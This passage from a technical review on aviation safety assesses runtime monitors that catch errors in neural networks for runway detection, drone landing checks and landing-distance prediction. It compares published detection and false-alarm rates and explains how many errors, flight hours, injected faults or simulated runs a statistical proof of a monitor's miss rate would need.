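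A better argument for the operating-condition monitor is that it is meant to keep the network within its approved conditions, and the applicant has no permission to use even a correct answer outside them. About a fifth of the test images lay outside the approach limits. An aircraft on a normal approach would rarely exceed those limits, so in service the monitor would reject far fewer images and catch fewer errors.

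The experiment also combines errors of very different severity. The published precision and recall imply that the network drew about 1,988 boxes on 2,212 images, so at least 224 images had no box. Software with data showing that a runway should be in view can detect a missing box without a monitor. A box in the wrong place is more dangerous, but the paper doesn't give a separate detection rate for misplaced boxes.

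Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many correct images for use in a safety-critical system. The monitors' miss rate of 52% is also more than 5,000 times the limit in the landing-distance example.

### What happened with corrupted images

In a second experiment, the researchers altered all 2,212 images in 15 ways, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths. They left out the operating-condition monitor, which can't detect such changes. Seven of the 15 results, converted to rates, show the range:

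| Corruption | Network wrong | Image statistics: wrong / correct rejected | Internal values: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
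| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image-statistics monitor reduced residual hazard to zero in six of the 15 cases, but in each of them it rejected at least 99.8% of all images. Turning the network off would also have reduced the hazard to zero. In six of the other nine cases, the monitor rejected a larger share of the correct images than of the wrong ones. Medium frosted blur is the most worrying of these because the network's error rate nearly doubled, to 39%, while the monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

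This monitor detects some kinds of image damage well, but within a given kind it doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. Turning the network off is reasonable in strong noise, when four predictions in five are wrong. In light noise, turning it off discards a network that is still correct on 68% of the images. Dario and colleagues accept this because such corruption is rare. The fallback must then work in the same conditions, so it can't depend on a pilot seeing the runway through the same fog.

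The internal-value monitor did worst in strong noise, where it rejected 6% of wrong images and 46% of correct ones. This may be because it tests the values behind each box the network draws. If noise stops the network from drawing any box, the monitor may have nothing to test.

### From single images to whole operations

A monitor can score well on single images and still give poor results for the operation as a whole. In the paper that introduced the three measures, Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Its monitor checked the image contrast and checked for boxes that appeared suddenly. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They made 53 runs of 220 images each and added various faults to the images.

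The monitor caught 76% of the errors and rejected 9% of the correct predictions when scored on individual images. Without the monitor, the car would have collided in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented only half of those collisions, and it cut the car's driving time by 80%. Each run has 220 images, so even a modest false-alarm rate makes an unnecessary stop almost certain.

They found a similar gap for a drone that looks for an emergency landing site in a city. Its monitor examines each candidate site more closely and rejects those that seem to contain a road or a building. The monitor removed 81% of the hazard when they scored each candidate separately, but only 34% when they scored the site the drone finally chose. The first score ignores false alarms, but if a false alarm makes the monitor reject the only safe site, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it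 is.

Dario and colleagues scored each image separately, so their results don't show how many approaches would include an undetected error or a false alarm. For the landing-distance system, the tester should count both by approach, as in its requirements.

### Operating limits tested on a drone

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests by the German Aerospace Center. A drone used a neural network to look for people on a landing pad, as an air taxi might before landing. A monitor checked that the drone stayed inside a set area, at a height of 20 to 50 metres and a speed of up to 10 metres per second, with its camera angled within 10 degrees of vertical.

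The team used mannequins in place of people. They made 12 flights, deliberately breaking at least one of the limits on six of them, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled 587 of these by hand and found 684 mannequins in them. Across all conditions, the network detected 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were right. Within the limits, it detected 87%, and 96% of its detections were right.

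These figures describe the network, not the monitor. Torens and colleagues don't report how many images the limits exclude, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. But the figures do set a minimum for the share of missed mannequins that the limits excluded. The network found about 349 mannequins in total and missed 335. Even if all 349 had been in images within the limits, those images would have contained only about 401 mannequins, including 52 that the network missed. The limits therefore excluded at least 83% of the missed mannequins, after allowing for rounding. They may also have excluded most of the correct detections.

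Operating limits did much better here than in the runway experiment, partly because the team chose extreme conditions. One flight was at 80 metres, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. A person seen from 80 metres covers few pixels, so height directly affects the network's accuracy. In the runway experiment, by contrast, the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the limits and 20% of those inside. An operating limit can catch errors only if the network gets worse when the aircraft crosses it, which a developer can measure before flight.

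For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Three of the four image statistics barely changed, but the fourth, the amount of edges, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would detect this blur perfectly. Dario and colleagues based their image-statistics monitor on this work, but it caught only 16% of the errors under medium frosted blur. One successful test with tape is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of blur.

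### The published results side by side

The table adds three results from earlier sections for comparison.

| Study and function | Monitor | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, 2026: finding runways | All three monitors | 48% | 39% | 2,212 synthetic images |
| The same | Internal values only | 20% | 8% | The same |
| Torens and colleagues, 2025: finding people | Operating limits | At least 83% of missed mannequins | Not reported | 587 images from drone flights |
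| Valentin and colleagues, 2026: locating runway corners | Patterns in internal values | Not measured on the network's errors | Not measured | Crops with and without a runway |
| Valentin and colleagues, 2025: locating runway corners | Fit to the runway's shape | Clear separation for one simulated fault, no rate given | Not reported | Test images with a simulated fault |
| Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022: predicting balanced field length | Sensitivity to small input changes | 73% | About 0.3% | 1,960 test inputs, 22 large errors |

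The sensitivity monitor has by far the best combination of rates. Its network takes a list of numbers as input, as the landing-distance network does, rather than images. But the monitor caught 16 of 22 errors (73%), and with so few errors to test on, the true detection rate could be from about 50% to 90%.

None of these studies tested a monitor on the same network with real flight data and reported both rates. A developer can't simply adopt a figure from the table. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's measured performance applies only to the network and operating conditions of the test.

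### How many errors a proof needs

Suppose a monitor misses each error with probability $m$, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of $n$ errors is $(1-m)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit, the tester needs enough errors that a monitor exactly at the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

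The invented landing-distance network makes one error per 1,000 flight hours, which gives these test sizes:

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed, with none missed | Flight hours to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 million |

If the monitor misses one error during the test, the number of errors needed in the last row rises to about 47,000. A monitor that just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, would pass the 29,956-error test only 22% of the time. A monitor would need a miss rate of about 1 in 284,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

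Testing the monitor separately doesn't reduce the flight hours needed if the errors have to arise naturally. The whole system may show an undetected wrong distance no more than $10^{-7}$ times per hour, and proving that directly would also take about 30 million hours without such an error. For a Catastrophic failure, with a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, it would take 3 billion hours. Valentin and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are roughly 40 million commercial flights worldwide each year. At two hours per flight, all the world's airlines would need nearly 40 years to fly 3 billion hours.

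The runway experiment shows how far current test sets are from this. Even if the monitors had caught all 447 wrong images, the result would only have ruled out a miss rate above about 1 in 150. Errors on the same runway are also not independent, so if each of the 79 runways counted as one test, a perfect score would only rule out a miss rate above about 1 in 27.

The limit on false alarms is much easier to test because almost every approach provides evidence. The developer needs about 3,000 approaches with no false alarm to show that the monitor rejects correct predictions on no more than 1 approach in 1,000.

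The landing-distance table check and the Safety Net avoid this sampling problem because developers can test them exhaustively. Sampling is still necessary for errors those tests don't cover, including errors from false sensor readings.

### Fault injection, simulation and replay

Developers can't wait 30 million hours for errors, so they have to produce them or find them in other data.

| Method | What it supplies | What it assumes |
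|---|---|---|
| Fault injection: put errors in on purpose | As many errors as the tester wants | The injected errors resemble those in service |
| Simulation: run the system in an artificial world | Errors that the network itself makes | Simulated inputs look like real ones, and dangerous conditions arise as often as in service |
| Replay: run recorded flights through the system | Real inputs with real noise | The recorded flights represent future ones, and the monitor's decisions would not have changed what happened next |

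**Fault injection** can supply 30,000 errors in an afternoon, but the result applies only to the kinds of error the tester thought of. Suppose the landing-distance monitor catches every injected error, but 1% of real errors are of a kind the tester did not inject, and the monitor misses half of those. Its real miss rate is then 0.5%, or 50 times the limit. The tester also has to choose how large the errors are, and the 2025 runway-corner study did not vary their size. For landing distances, most of the injected errors should make the prediction only slightly more than 10% too short, because those errors are the hardest to catch.

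Where the tester injects a fault also affects what the test can measure. If the tester changes the network's output from 1,620 metres to 1,400, the network's internal values stay normal, so the test can't show whether a trust flag that uses those values works. A false weight reading affects the network and the checks in the same way as a real sensor fault. A requirement for the test could read, "The tester shall inject each fault at the point where it would arise in service."

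**Simulation** produces errors that come from the network itself. If a simulator ran 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers, it would complete 30 million flight hours in 30 hours. Making the simulated inputs realistic is the hard part. Dario and colleagues' dataset also contains real landing footage, but they did not use it because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. Their detection rates may therefore not apply to images from a real camera. Guerin and colleagues assumed that their car could stop instantly, which makes late alarms look harmless.

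A tester can save time by simulating more of the conditions in which the network is often wrong, but must then weight the results by how common those conditions are in service. If half of the simulated landings are on wet runways with a tailwind, compared with 2% in service, each error from those landings should count 1/25 as much as in an unweighted test.

**Replay** is best for measuring false alarms, because an airline can obtain 3,000 recorded approaches. It produces few wrong predictions, and the tester has to know the right answer for each prediction. Torens and colleagues labelled only about 8% of their images by hand. For landing distance, the tester would have to calculate what the aircraft needed from its recorded weight, speed and braking. The recorded stopping distance can't be used as the right answer because most crews don't brake as hard as they can.

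Replaying a recorded flight works for testing checks on a network that only feeds a display, but not on one that steers the aircraft. If the monitor had rejected a steering command during the real flight, the aircraft would have taken a different path, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. A simulator can calculate the new path.

Injecting faults into recorded approaches combines the methods, giving realistic inputs and plenty of errors. But ten faults in each of 3,000 approaches are not 30,000 independent tests. If the monitor's misses depend mainly on the approach, there are only 3,000 independent cases, enough to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. The test report should therefore give the number of separate approaches, runways and fault types as well as the number of errors.
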